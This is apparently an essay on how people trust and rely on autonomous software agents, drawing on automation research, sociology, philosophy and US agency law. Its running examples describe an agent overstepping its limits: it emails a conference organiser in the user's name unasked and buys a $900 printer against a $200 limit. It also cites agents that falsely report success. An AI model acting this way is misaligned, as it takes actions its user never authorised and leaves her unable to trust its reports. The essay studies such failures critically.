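# Trust and Expectations When People Rely on Autonomous Software Agents

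## What it means to rely on a software agent

A software agent is a program that carries out a task for someone and chooses at least some of the steps itself. People use them to shop, send email, change files and negotiate. The user is the person who sets the task and for whom the program acts. A third party is anyone else who deals with the agent, such as an airline or a shop, except the company that supplies the agent. Lawyers have an older use for the word "agent", usually for a person with authority to act for somebody else. From here on, "agent" means software and "human agent" means a person in that role.

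Researchers who study trust in software agents borrow heavily from management scholars who studied how colleagues depend on one another, and from engineers and psychologists who studied autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. Neither set of ideas fits software agents perfectly.

### One flight

Suppose a user types, "Book me a flight to Lisbon for the conference, arriving Thursday, not too expensive." On a travel website, she would have to choose the airport, fare and seat herself. Working from her sentence, the agent picks the sites to search, compares fares, fills in her details and pays with the card on file, and she is glad not to have to do these steps herself.

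But her sentence doesn't cover most of what could go wrong. Is €310 "not too expensive"? Is a six-hour stopover worth a saving of €80? May the agent buy a non-refundable ticket, or open an account in her name to get a discount? Settling all of this in advance would be about as much work as booking the flight herself, so she leaves these decisions to the agent. Delegation here means handing over a task together with some discretion over how it is done.

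She also relies on the agent to tell her what happened. When it finishes, it writes "All done, you land at 14:20 on Thursday", and unless she opens the airline's confirmation, she has only that message to go on. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents fail their users, divides delegated work in much the same way. The agent interprets the request and plans, decides on actions as it goes, and decides how to report back. It can depart from what the user wanted at any of these stages, and a bad report can hide a departure at either of the first two.

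### Trust, reliance and calibration

An expectation can be a belief about what an agent can do, or a standard for what it should and may do. The user may believe that the agent can read a timetable. She may also hold that it should not spend €900 without asking, whatever she predicts it will do. (Whether people revise an expectation after a disappointment or insist on it is a distinction of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's, which the next section takes up.)

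*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. Under this definition, predictability is not enough for trust. A manager who punishes everyone who brings bad news is predictable, and for that reason nobody trusts him with bad news. Similarly, a user may know that an agent will always buy the cheapest ticket, even one with two night-time changes, and not trust it to book a trip. Going along with someone also doesn't prove trust when outside controls have removed the risk. If the airline refunds any ticket within a day, the user can let the agent buy one without trusting it much.

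Relying on a software agent means acting on the assumption that it will perform, whatever one feels about it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people and automated machinery, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but people act on their intentions only as far as circumstances allow. A user who trusts the agent may still book by hand because writing the request takes longer, while a user who distrusts it may use it anyway when short of time. A questionnaire about trust therefore measures something different from a log of who pressed "buy", and a good deal of confusion in this field comes from treating one as a measure of the other.

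Calibration is the match between how far people trust or rely on a system and how well it performs. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the system can do barely changes the person's trust. Specificity is whether trust is tied to a particular function and a particular moment, which seems too easy to overlook with agents.

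An agent may be excellent at comparing fares and poor at reading refund rules, so a user who trusts it equally for both tasks will misjudge its ability at one of them.

### Able to do it, and staying within bounds

A user who asks an agent to book her flight to a conference expects it to be able to do the task, which means finding a real seat, getting the date right and completing the payment. She also expects it to do only what she would allow, so it should not buy business class, sign her up for a credit card or write to the conference organisers on her behalf. An agent can easily meet one of these expectations without meeting the other. It might book an excellent flight at a price she would have refused, or fail to find any flight but never spend money without permission.

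According to Mayer and colleagues, people judge whether someone is trustworthy by their ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so people may trust an engineer to do an analysis but not to call an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good for the person who trusts you, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable, which includes doing what you say you will. The three can vary independently. For example, a mentor may be skilled and honest but feel no particular attachment to the junior colleague who confides in him.

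Ability applies directly to the flight. Restraint and truthful reporting of what the agent did both depend mostly on integrity. Benevolence matters when the instruction doesn't cover a decision and the agent has to choose as she would wish.

Lee and See base trust in automation on performance, process and purpose, which they match to ability, integrity and benevolence, in that order. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably, process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation, and purpose is why its designers built it. Process and integrity match least closely, because a method can suit a task well and still involve something the user would forbid.

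It is unclear whether a program can have integrity or benevolence. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties whom people perceive as acting with volition. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions, and that loyalty and benevolence are the most central elements of trust between people. They respond that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that people attribute motives to sophisticated machines anyway. For a flight agent, the question then becomes whether the supplier is benevolent, since it may earn a commission on some fares. The objection matters less for restraint, because a user can apply a rule such as "Ask me before you spend more than €400" to a program as readily as to a human assistant, without any view about what goes on inside either.

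Experimental evidence also gives some reason for caution when applying ideas about people to machines. Lee and See describe a study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some thought they were handing it to an automatic controller and others to a second operator, but the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more strongly related to the decision to delegate when participants thought their partner was a machine. When they thought their partner was human, how trustworthy they believed they appeared also mattered. This may be because people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but see it as their own when the partner is a machine.

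A pump controller can run the pump well or badly and do little else, so the question of restraint hardly arose. Mittal and colleagues note that older systems worked within fixed sets of actions, whereas current agents interpret loose instructions in ordinary language. They use the term "delegation failure" for when an agent carries out a task in a way that departs from what the user expected. In collecting users' complaints, they included accounts of agents that exceeded the scope of a request, took consequential actions without approval or falsely reported success. They excluded pure limits of capability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. The distinction is not always clear, because they count an agent that keeps running without making progress as a failure of conduct, though to its user this may look a lot like inability.

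### Relying too much and too little

The standard vocabulary for bad reliance comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who reviewed how operators use automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to stop monitoring it or to depend on its output when they should decide for themselves. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance.

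Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused its navigation system when they did not intervene after it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Both problems can also occur with an agent that searches for flights. A user who forwards the itinerary to her employer without reading it is misusing the agent if it often gets dates wrong. Repeating the whole search by hand every time is disuse if the agent almost never makes that mistake.

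According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the real problem is. Suppose a warning catches 95% of real faults but also sounds in 5% of cases without one. If one case in a thousand has a fault, a thousand cases produce about one true warning and fifty false ones, and people would learn to ignore it. Users can learn to ignore an agent's requests for confirmation in the same way. If the agent asks about every seat and bag, the user may click "yes" to everything, including a charge she would have refused.

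The evidence that Lee and See collect suggests that misuse of automation does not come from having a trusting personality. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but they say this explanation still needs testing.

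### From mail clerks to language models

Designers were arguing about these problems before agents could do much. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993), from the MIT Media Lab, described a "mail clerk" and a "calendar manager" that learned from their users' actions. The mail clerk stored features of each message, such as the sender and the words in the subject line, and what the user did with it. When a new message arrived, it used the most similar stored cases to predict the user's action and computed a confidence level.

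When its confidence passed a "tell-me" threshold, the program suggested the action. When its confidence passed a higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and kept a record that the user could inspect. Users set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, so they could require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse. In the flight example, the user might let the agent search at low confidence but pay only at very high confidence, or never. The confidence level is an estimate of the agent's ability, and the thresholds are a crude way for the user to state how much restraint she wants.

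Maes and Kozierok argued that an agent which starts out modest and improves gives its user time to learn how it makes decisions, so that trust can grow with experience. They argued that an agent that was sophisticated and autonomous from the first day would leave people feeling they had lost control. In a 1995 remark in Elon University's collection of predictions, Maes granted that anyone who delegates, to a person or a program, gives up some accuracy. The method also needed repetitive work, because the agent could not learn from a task the user did only once, such as booking a single flight to Lisbon.

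Trust does not always grow in the order that Maes and Kozierok hoped for. Lee and See cite experiments by Muir and Moray (1996) in which operators who had read a description of a machine's purpose began with high faith in it and judged its dependability and predictability only later. This is closer to what worried the cognitive scientist Donald Norman in *How Might People Interact with Agents* (1997). Norman expected the main difficulties with agents to be social. One was overblown expectations, which arise because researchers promise too much and people readily see human qualities in anything that appears slightly intelligent. When a system recognises spoken words, people assume that it understands language. A human face and a friendly voice make this worse.

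Norman also set out what would make agents acceptable. Users should be able to find out what an agent has done, trace its actions back and undo them, and be sure that it will not take expensive or unwanted actions without explicit permission. He guessed that people would want full reports at first and later find them annoying, but would always want to be able to ask for one, just as they like to be able to check a bank statement that rarely contains an error.

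Progress towards agents that could act in the marketplace was slow. In *On agent technology for e-commerce*, Fasli (2007) still described markets full of trading agents as a vision, and trust as a fundamental issue to resolve first. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changed what tasks agents could take on. Mittal and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the maker of the coding agent Claude Code, which found that the share of interactions where users delegated a task to it rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August.

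By late 2026, agents could plan and carry out long, multi-step tasks from a loosely worded request, use connected services such as email, and pass parts of a job to other agents. In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users what they used agents for. Brainstorming was the most common use (96%), followed by building software features (84%), reviewing or understanding code (79%) and searching the web (74%). Just over half used agents for administrative tasks (55%) and for planning and organisation (53%). The researchers had recruited people who already delegated often, and 45% of them worked in software engineering, so the figures are a poor guide to how the general public uses agents.

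### Which evidence answers which question

Nearly every question about the flight needs a different kind of evidence. Whether a program can betray its user or only break down is a question for sociology and philosophy. The law of agency bears on when an airline may hold the user to a ticket she never saw. To learn whether she would trust the agent more if it asked before paying, researchers can run an experiment that changes only that feature, though such experiments usually involve small stakes and last a short time.

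Usage records show what people do with agents in their own work, but seldom why. Complaints include more of the reasons, but only from people annoyed enough to write. Researchers can survey people who have never used an agent about what they would let one do, but the answers may differ from what those people will actually allow. An incident report can establish that an agent bought the wrong ticket, but not how often that happens. Who pays for the ticket is a matter for courts and legislators.

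## What sociology and philosophy say about trusting software

The user with the conference in Lisbon asks her agent to find the cheapest flight that gets her there in time for her talk on Thursday. The agent finds that flights on Friday cost much less. Without asking her, it emails the conference organiser in her name to ask whether the talk can move to Friday. The message is polite and accurate. That evening she finds the email in her sent folder and sees that the organiser has replied that Friday would be fine.

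She may mind this even though it is not an error like a missed flight or a wrong date, and may even save her money. Sociologists and philosophers have several accounts of what trust is and how it fails, and these differ on whether she has a complaint and against whom. Most of the accounts are about people, and several are older than the web.

### Familiarity, confidence and trust

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished several states of mind that people ordinarily call "trust." *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000) starts with familiarity, which is roughly knowing one's way around. Nobody decides to be familiar with something, and people can trust only within a world they already know. Someone who has used email for twenty years knows who will see a message and that she usually can't take it back. She has no such familiarity with a program that writes to people on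 its own initiative.

Luhmann defines confidence as expecting things to go well without considering any alternative. People go for a walk without wondering whether a car will leave the road and hit them, because it rarely happens and they wouldn't know what else to do. Trust begins with a choice, such as buying a used car or leaving a babysitter alone in the flat, where people could avoid the risk by giving up the benefit. Luhmann adds that the possible damage has to be greater than the advantage they hope for, since otherwise they can work out that the risk is acceptable. His definition of trust is narrower than the willingness to be vulnerable that Mayer and colleagues described, because someone can be willing to be vulnerable without weighing an alternative.

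Whether something counts as confidence or trust depends on whether the person sees the harm as depending on something she did, not on how likely the harm is. She blames the outside world when confidence fails, but when trust fails she has to ask why she took the risk. If the user connected the agent to her mailbox herself, after thinking about what it might do there, she trusted it and may now regret that. If her employer built it into the office mail program and she can't remove it, she had confidence in it at most, and she will blame the employer or the software. The organiser made no choice, so for him a stray message from somebody's agent is a danger, like the car on Sunday afternoon.

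Confidence can turn into trust and back. Luhmann suggests that elections turn some political confidence into trust, because they give voters a choice, and that this trust turns back into confidence once voters conclude that voting changes nothing. Users' trust in agents could easily become confidence in the same way if suppliers switch on by default what early users had to choose. Luhmann's distinction is hard for an observer to apply, though, because it depends on how people see their situation. He grants that a patient can see going to the doctor as a risky choice or as unavoidable. A user who clicks "allow" on a permission screen has made a choice in his sense only if she considered refusing.

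Losing trust and losing confidence also have different effects. People who lack trust hold back from the activity. In Luhmann's example, wealthy Brazilians put their money into superfluous apartment buildings instead of industry. Similarly, a user who distrusts her agent would keep it away from her mail. People who lack confidence feel alienated but may have no way to leave, so an office worker who has lost confidence in the agent her employer chose would keep using it and complain.

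### Learning from the email or objecting to it

Luhmann also distinguished two kinds of expectation by how people react when one is disappointed. According to *Unlocking Luhmann*, a glossary of his theory (Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito, 2021), people can hardly avoid reacting to a disappointment, so it helps to know in advance how they will react. An expectation is cognitive if people change it to fit what happened, and normative if they keep it and treat the other side as having departed from it. Science relies mainly on cognitive expectations, since a finding that contradicts a theory is a reason to change the theory. Law relies on normative ones, since a theft is no reason to change the law against theft.

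Suppose the same thing happens to two users, Ines and Marta. Ines concludes that such agents send messages when they find a reason to. She adds "drafts only, never send" to her standing instructions and thinks no more about it. If she blames anyone, she blames herself for connecting the mailbox.

Marta concludes that nobody should send mail in her name without asking. She will keep expecting agents to ask, even though she now knows some don't. She writes to the supplier to ask for an explanation. If the supplier replied that agents simply behave this way, Marta would take that as an admission of fault, while Ines would find it informative.

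Both women may change the same setting. Marta can guard against a repeat and still believe that what happened was wrong, just as someone who locks her front door can still believe that burglary is wrong. So if a log shows that a user withdrew permission to send mail, no one can tell from it which kind of expectation she had. Her complaint might show this, and so would her answer if someone asked whether the supplier owes her anything, given that she lost no money.

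Baraldi and colleagues note that people often mix the two kinds of expectation, and Marta probably does too. She might readily accept that her agent writes stiff prose but refuse to accept that it is allowed to write to anyone. Marta's and Ines's reactions both have merit. If every user responded like Ines, the supplier would have little reason to make its agents ask first, and asking first might stop being a standard. But users who responded like Marta and took no precautions would keep getting unwelcome surprises.

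Companies make promises and can break them, so Marta's complaint against the supplier is easy to understand. A complaint against the agent itself is much more puzzling because it seems to require that the agent could owe her something, and sociologists and philosophers disagree about whether it could.

### Trust as a bet

Ines can avoid the question by treating her agent as a gamble. The American sociologist James Coleman thought that placing trust is always a gamble. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1981/82), he retells a story about Hambros, a London merchant bank. Late one Friday, a Norwegian shipowner rang to say that a yard in Amsterdam would not release his ship until he had paid £200,000. Waiting until Monday would have cost him at least £20,000. The manager at Hambros had an Amsterdam bank pay the yard within minutes, with no contract or other paperwork.

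The manager put resources at another man's disposal. He would be better off if the shipowner was trustworthy and worse off if he wasn't. Coleman argues that someone in this position needs to consider only what a gambler would: how much he may lose, how much he may win and the chance of winning. In symbols, it makes sense to place trust when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

where p is the chance of good performance, G is the gain if it comes and L is the loss if it doesn't. Solving for p gives p > L / (G + L).

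Suppose that letting the agent write to the organiser unsupervised saves the user time worth $20, and that a bad message would cost her $400, perhaps because the organiser cancels a paid talk. Then p has to exceed 400/420, or about 0.952. Even an agent that gets 95% of messages right would cost her an average of $1 per message (0.95 × $20 − 0.05 × $400 = −$1). At 99%, she would gain an average of $15.80.

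An undo option can greatly lower the threshold for p. Suppose her mail program holds every message for ten minutes, and she catches nine out of ten bad messages in that time at no cost. The average loss from a bad message falls to $40, and the threshold falls to 40/60, or about 0.667. She could now sensibly use an agent with p = 0.8, which would have lost her $64 per message without the undo option. But the benefit depends heavily on whether she actually checks the messages. If she catches only half of the bad ones, the threshold is 0.909. Checking also takes time. If that time costs her $15 per message and she again catches nine in ten, a good message is worth only $5 to her and a bad one costs $55 on average, so the threshold rises to about 0.917.

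Like an undo button, a guarantee from someone else can reduce what a person stands to lose. The bank in Amsterdam hardly needed to trust the shipowner, because Hambros guaranteed the debt. Coleman distinguishes intermediaries who act as advisers, and risk only their reputation for good judgement, from guarantors, who lose resources if the outcome is bad. A supplier that advertises its agent as reliable is closer to an adviser. If it promised to reimburse losses from unauthorised messages, it would be a guarantor, and the user's L would fall.

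The formula doesn't show how the user could learn p. Coleman says that p is often the least well known of the three quantities, and the Hambros manager called his decision an equation with one unknown. A high threshold makes it harder to check whether p is high enough. If each message is an independent trial, the user would need to see 62 good ones in a row to rule out, at the usual 5% significance level, that p is only 0.952. The supplier may well have changed the underlying model by then. The formula also assumes that she neither likes nor dislikes risk, but someone who would struggle to absorb a $400 loss should demand a higher p.

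Users can also disagree about what counts as good performance. The email about moving the talk was well written and got a friendly reply. Ines may consider it a success, but Marta considers it a failure however much money it saves. Marta could try to put a price on being overruled and add that to L, but by then she would already have decided that the agent did something wrong. The calculation also leaves out the organiser's wasted time, unless the user cares about it.

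The encyclopedia article *Trust* (Frederiksen, 2017) reports two criticisms from other rational choice scholars. One is that people don't have time to estimate gains, losses and probabilities, so they mostly use rules of thumb. The other comes from Russell Hardin, who argued that Coleman fails to distinguish between trust (an expectation), trustworthiness (a quality of the other party) and entrusting something (which carries the risk). For Hardin, a trustworthy person takes your interests into account because she has an interest in continuing the relationship. It is hard to see how a software agent could have such an interest. Its supplier does want to keep subscribers, but may care very little about any one email.

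The formula is still useful because it shows why the same user might reasonably let an agent draft messages all day but never let it send one.

### Treating the agent as somebody

People argue with software agents, ask them for reasons and tell them off, but they don't treat a roulette wheel this way. In *Rights of Non-humans?*, the legal theorist Gunther Teubner (2007) explains this behaviour without assuming that people are confused. The paper opens with a church court in Autun, France, which tried the local rats in 1522 for eating the barley crop. The rats' lawyer won on a point of procedure. Historians have good records of more than two hundred animal trials in Western Europe between the ninth and nineteenth centuries.

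Teubner argues that treating a non-human as a person is a way of coping with uncertainty about it. In the email example, the user can't find out what inside the agent led it to write to the organiser. On his account, she would therefore treat it as a black box, which she can learn about only by trying things and watching what happens. She would then suppose that it makes choices, and that its choices depend on what it expects of her, just as hers depend on what she expects of it. Sociologists call this situation double contingency. Usually she would also assume that the agent is someone she can address, who has preferences and understands what she tells it.

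Double contingency is easier to see between people. As Baraldi and colleagues explain it, each person has to predict what the other will do and also form expectations about what the other expects. Suppose a human assistant is about to write to the organiser but stops because he expects that his employer expects him to check with her first. She lets him use her mailbox unsupervised because she expects him to realise this.

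According to Teubner, a user who personifies the agent is still uncertain, but about how a partner will react to her rather than about what causes its behaviour. She can work on this uncertainty, whereas she could do nothing with the one about causes. For example, she can write "Ask me before you contact anyone", give the agent a similar task and see what it does. Someone playing chess against a computer does much the same when he asks himself what it is planning. Teubner compares his view with that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can often predict a system's behaviour by treating it as rational. Teubner requires only that the partner's conduct make sense as a response, not that the partner be rational.

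He sees "persons", even human ones, as constructs that let communication continue, and he doesn't claim that software has a mind. He compares talking to software with prayer, where the exchange continues whatever one thinks about who is listening. He considers personification one strategy among many, and thinks it works only under certain conditions. Apart from organisations, the most likely non-human partners are adaptable software agents and domesticated animals. Different parts of society may admit different actors, so a program could count as an actor in some markets and perhaps in court while having no moral standing.

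Luhmann, on whose theory Teubner builds, raises a serious difficulty. Teubner reports that for Luhmann, artificial intelligence manipulates symbols but does not form meaning. If so, only the user has expectations, and the contingency isn't double. Teubner accepts that the relation is lopsided and replies that the fiction is enough to keep the exchange going. But an exchange can keep going while misleading the user. Suppose she asks the agent why it sent the email, and it writes, "I thought it would save you money. I won't do it again." A human assistant who wrote this would be giving a reason and making a promise. The agent's answer makes her feel less uncertain without giving her good grounds, because it may have little to do with the process that produced the email, and if the agent keeps no record of the conversation, the promise won't affect what it does next week.

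This only slightly weakens Teubner's explanation of why people personify software, since a habit can be understandable and still serve people badly. It weakens his description of personification as one of the most successful ways of coping with uncertainty more. His best examples of success are companies and states, which have people in them who can remember a promise and keep it.

Teubner's partial answer is that the relevant actor is often a combination of human and machine. The agent wrote to the organiser in the user's name and from her account, and he replied to "her". Teubner thinks such a combination can't be reduced to the human in it, because the machine influences what the pair does, much as a company can pursue interests that differ from its managers'. That seems right for this email, which the user would never have written, but it doesn't help her decide whether to believe the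 agent's apology.

### Trusted, or only relied on

Philosophers have mostly asked whether it could ever be appropriate to feel wronged by a thing. Much of their debate goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which observed that people can go on relying on others after they have stopped trusting them. If someone has poisoned food on the local shop's shelves, customers may still have to shop there. They can rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, and on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners. Trusting the shopkeeper would mean relying on his good will towards them.

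For Baier, trust differs from mere reliance in how people can react when things go badly. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. If an agent has no good will, its user is in the same position as the neighbours. She counted on a regular pattern that broke, and any good will she can sensibly look for is the supplier's.

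However, another part of Baier's account fits the email surprisingly well. She suggests thinking of trust as entrusting someone with something you care about and leaving him some discretion over how to look after it. He can then fail by taking on too much. Her example is a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. He has been untrustworthy as a babysitter, however kind his intentions. A friend who hears about your troubles and sets about removing their cause without consulting you may fail in the same way.

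The user entrusted the agent with a search for flights, but it also took charge of the timing of her talk, and a good result doesn't obviously excuse that. Still, not every unrequested act is a breach. Baier says that if a stranger in a library pushed you out of the way of falling books, you would be grateful, although you had trusted him only to leave you alone. She relies on normal people's ability to pick up cues about the limits of what others have entrusted to them. We can test whether a given agent has this ability without settling whether it has good will.

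*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier allowed for breaches of trust that merely let someone down, although many later philosophers read her as saying that every breach is a betrayal. "My email agent betrayed me" sounds absurd to most people, so if every breach of trust were a betrayal, there would be little case for saying that people trust software. People do say that software let them down, but they also say this about cars, so the phrase may not be evidence of trust.

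Baier also disagreed that trust is a decision. *Baier's Hume* explains that she thought trust usually starts out automatic and unchosen, so we need to explain why people stop trusting or trust someone with fewer things. People weigh trust as a bet, as Coleman describes, only much later, if at all. On this view, the user may have trusted her agent not to write to the organiser without ever thinking about it, which Luhmann would call confidence, and found out that she had trusted it when she looked in her sent folder.

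Good will is a demanding requirement even between people, since we trust many professionals who have no special feeling for us. Katherine Hawley (2014), in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment*, replaced good will with commitment. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet it. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch because she misjudges quantities, and you come to rely on eating her leftovers. If she finishes it all one day, you may go hungry, but she hasn't broken your trust, because she never committed to feeding you.

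By this standard, trust and distrust depend on who committed to what about the email. If the supplier states on its website that the agent "asks before it sends", the supplier has made a commitment and failed to meet it. The case is less clear if the agent itself wrote "I'll check with you first" earlier in the conversation. That is worded as a commitment, but a commitment must also bind someone. If there is no one on the agent's side for it to bind, Hawley's account rules out both trust and distrust of the agent. A user who says "I don't trust it with my mail" would then mean only that she won't rely on it.

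Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applied this kind of reasoning to AI. Ryan argued that AI lacks the emotions needed for trust based on good will, and that it can't be held responsible, as trust based on obligations requires. AI does satisfy accounts of trust based on rational prediction, but Ryan thinks those accounts describe reliance rather than trust. He also worried that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

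Some on this side of the debate define trust by the attitude of the person who trusts. Richard Holton (1994), in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe*, proposed that to trust someone is to rely on her while being ready to feel betrayed if she fails you and grateful if she doesn't. By this definition, Marta seems to have trusted her agent if she was ready to feel betrayed by it, whether or not that feeling was appropriate.

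The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone wanted to build programs that could decide which other programs to depend on, so they needed a concept of trust that applied to software from the start. In *Principles of Trust for MAS* (1998; MAS stands for multi-agent systems), they analysed trust in terms of goals and beliefs. The user has a goal, such as getting to Lisbon cheaply. She believes that the agent can help and will do so, and that she needs it or is at least better off with it. If these beliefs are strong enough, she delegates the task. The agent she trusts does not need goals or beliefs of its own.

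They later argued against reducing trust to a single probability, as Coleman's formula does. Suppose two agents each succeed nine times out of ten, but one sometimes gets dates wrong and the other sometimes contacts people without permission. Both have p = 0.9, but the user should double-check the first agent's dates and restrict the second's access to her mail. An account that separates beliefs about an agent's ability from beliefs about its dispositions can explain why the precautions differ.

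In related work on delegation, Falcone and Castelfranchi also distinguished ways a helper can depart from a request. In overhelp, the helper does what was asked and more. In hypercritical help, the helper drops the request in favour of what the helper believes are the user's real interests. If the agent delivered a list of Thursday flights and also wrote to the organiser, it overhelped. If it never looked for a Thursday flight because it treated saving money as what the user really wanted, the help was hypercritical. Either way, the user had a false belief about how far the agent would go. Ines responds by correcting that belief, while Marta's complaint also depends on the belief that someone ought to have held back.

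C. Thi Nguyen defends a wider concept of trust on other grounds. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), he argues that one way to trust something is to rely on it and stop asking whether it is reliable, as a climber does with her rope. People make such things part of how they act, so he thinks a smartphone can betray us in the same way our own memory can. His view accounts for a loss in the email case that the commitment view doesn't. The user had stopped looking in her sent folder, but now she checks it several times a day and no longer has the ease of not thinking about it.

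The difficulty for Nguyen is that being shaken is different from being wronged. A climber whose rope frays may never feel comfortable on a rope again, but the rope did not wrong her, and any grievance she has is with the manufacturer. So the dispute seems to be partly about words. The user can trust her agent in Nguyen's sense and trust its supplier in Hawley's, and one email can damage both. The choice of concept makes a practical difference to how people assign responsibility, and Ryan's worry has some force there, because a user who directs all her resentment at the agent may never write to the company that let it send mail without asking.

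### From concepts to actual users

Luhmann warned that a conceptual distinction is not yet an empirical theory. His definitions cannot show how many users react like Ines, or whether the same person reacts like Ines when the organiser is friendly and like Marta when he is annoyed.

In *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, Frederiksen used interviews to study trust between people and concluded that trust and risk are better understood as different ways of seeing a situation than as parts of one decision. If this is also true of trust in agents, asking users to estimate p, G and L may itself lead them to think in terms of risk, so that their answers reveal little about the trust they had before anyone asked.

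Theory is more useful for deciding what to ask. Ines and Marta could both answer "no" to a survey question such as "Do you trust your agent?", Ines because she predicts that it will send more emails and Marta because she thinks it had no right to send the first. A researcher could distinguish these reasons by describing the email, including its good result, and asking whether it is likely to happen again, whether anybody did something wrong and, if so, who. Coleman's condition also gives researchers a prediction to test, that users will accept a less reliable agent once they have a dependable undo button. If many users still refuse, they are objecting to something other than the expected loss.

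But evidence from users can't settle the philosophical dispute by itself. Even if every user in a study felt betrayed by their agent, Hawley could still be right that software has no commitments to break, because the users could all be mistaken.

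## How the law of agency treats authority and reliance

Under long-settled law, a person who agrees to act for someone else owes her certain duties and can often commit her to a contract with a third party. Philosophers disagree about whether a software agent can owe its user anything.

The person who gives a human agent a task relies on him to do as she asked, while the third party he deals with relies on his power to bind her. A shop, for instance, can ship goods on his word and expect her to pay. If he exceeds his authority, either she or the third party may have to bear the loss, even though both behaved sensibly.

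Suppose a user tells her software agent, "Buy me a printer for under $200." The agent can log in to her account at an online shop, where her card is on file, and it orders a printer for $900. Does she have to pay, and can she get the extra $700 back from anyone?

### Assent, benefit and control

American lawyers usually start from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. No single federal statute governs the field. The Restatement isn't legislation either, but courts and legislatures widely treat it as authoritative, as Cheong, Hua and colleagues note in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*.

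The Restatement defines agency as a relationship that the principal and the agent both assent to, in which the agent acts on the principal's behalf and is subject to the principal's control. Control includes the right to give new instructions along the way and to end the relationship. The relationship is also fiduciary, which means the agent must put the principal's interests before his own.

Agency can arise casually. If a woman asks her nephew to pick up a printer for her and he says "sure", she has probably made him her agent. The shop that sells him the printer also does something she wants, but it is not her agent, because it acts for itself and she has no right to direct it.

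### Does she owe the shop $900?

It helps to begin with a human assistant who has the user's login and makes the same purchase.

An agent has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. Some of this authority is implied, because nobody spells out every step. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a manager who at 3 p.m. tells an assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and then picks up the phone. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Given the urgency and the lack of detail, the assistant probably had implied authority to choose the expensive option.

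By the same test, the assistant who buys the printer can choose the brand and the shop, and probably pay a few dollars for delivery. If the printer costs $195 and tax brings the total to $210, his authority is less clear. He has no actual authority to buy a $900 printer, because he can't reasonably believe that "under $200" allows it.

The shop may still be able to hold her to the order through apparent authority. This exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an employee whose company gave him a business card reading "VP of Operations". A seller may rely on the title even if the company has privately told the employee not to sign large contracts.

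In the printer case, the user gave the assistant her login and left her card on the account. A shop that knows customers let assistants order for them could reasonably conclude that he is allowed to buy office equipment, and it cannot know about the $200 limit. She would then probably owe $900. The shop's case would be weaker if he had ordered forty printers for a one-bedroom flat. It would fail if the only evidence of his authority were his assurance that he could spend what he liked, because the shop's belief must be based on her conduct.

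Estoppel covers some cases in which the principal never indicated that anyone had authority. Under the Restatement, she can be liable if she carelessly or deliberately caused the third party's belief, or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The third party must also have justifiably changed its position to its detriment. Suppose the assistant copied the card number without permission and ordered the $900 printer from a shop she had never used. On Monday the shop emails her that it will start customising the printer on Thursday. She reads the email and does nothing, and the shop does the work. She may then be unable to deny that he was acting for her. If she had objected on Tuesday, the shop would not have done the work in reliance on her silence.

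She can also become liable later by ratifying the purchase, for example by keeping the printer once she knows what it cost. If she isn't liable on any of these grounds, the shop can seek compensation from the assistant. Anyone who deals on another's behalf implicitly guarantees that he has authority to do so, and Riedl and Desai point out that a third party can sue him for its loss if he has none.

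### What the assistant owes her

The user may owe the shop $900 and still have a good claim against the assistant. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a human agent spends $150 on a delivery despite the principal's $100 limit, and would have to cover the extra $50 himself. By the same reasoning, the assistant would owe the user $700.

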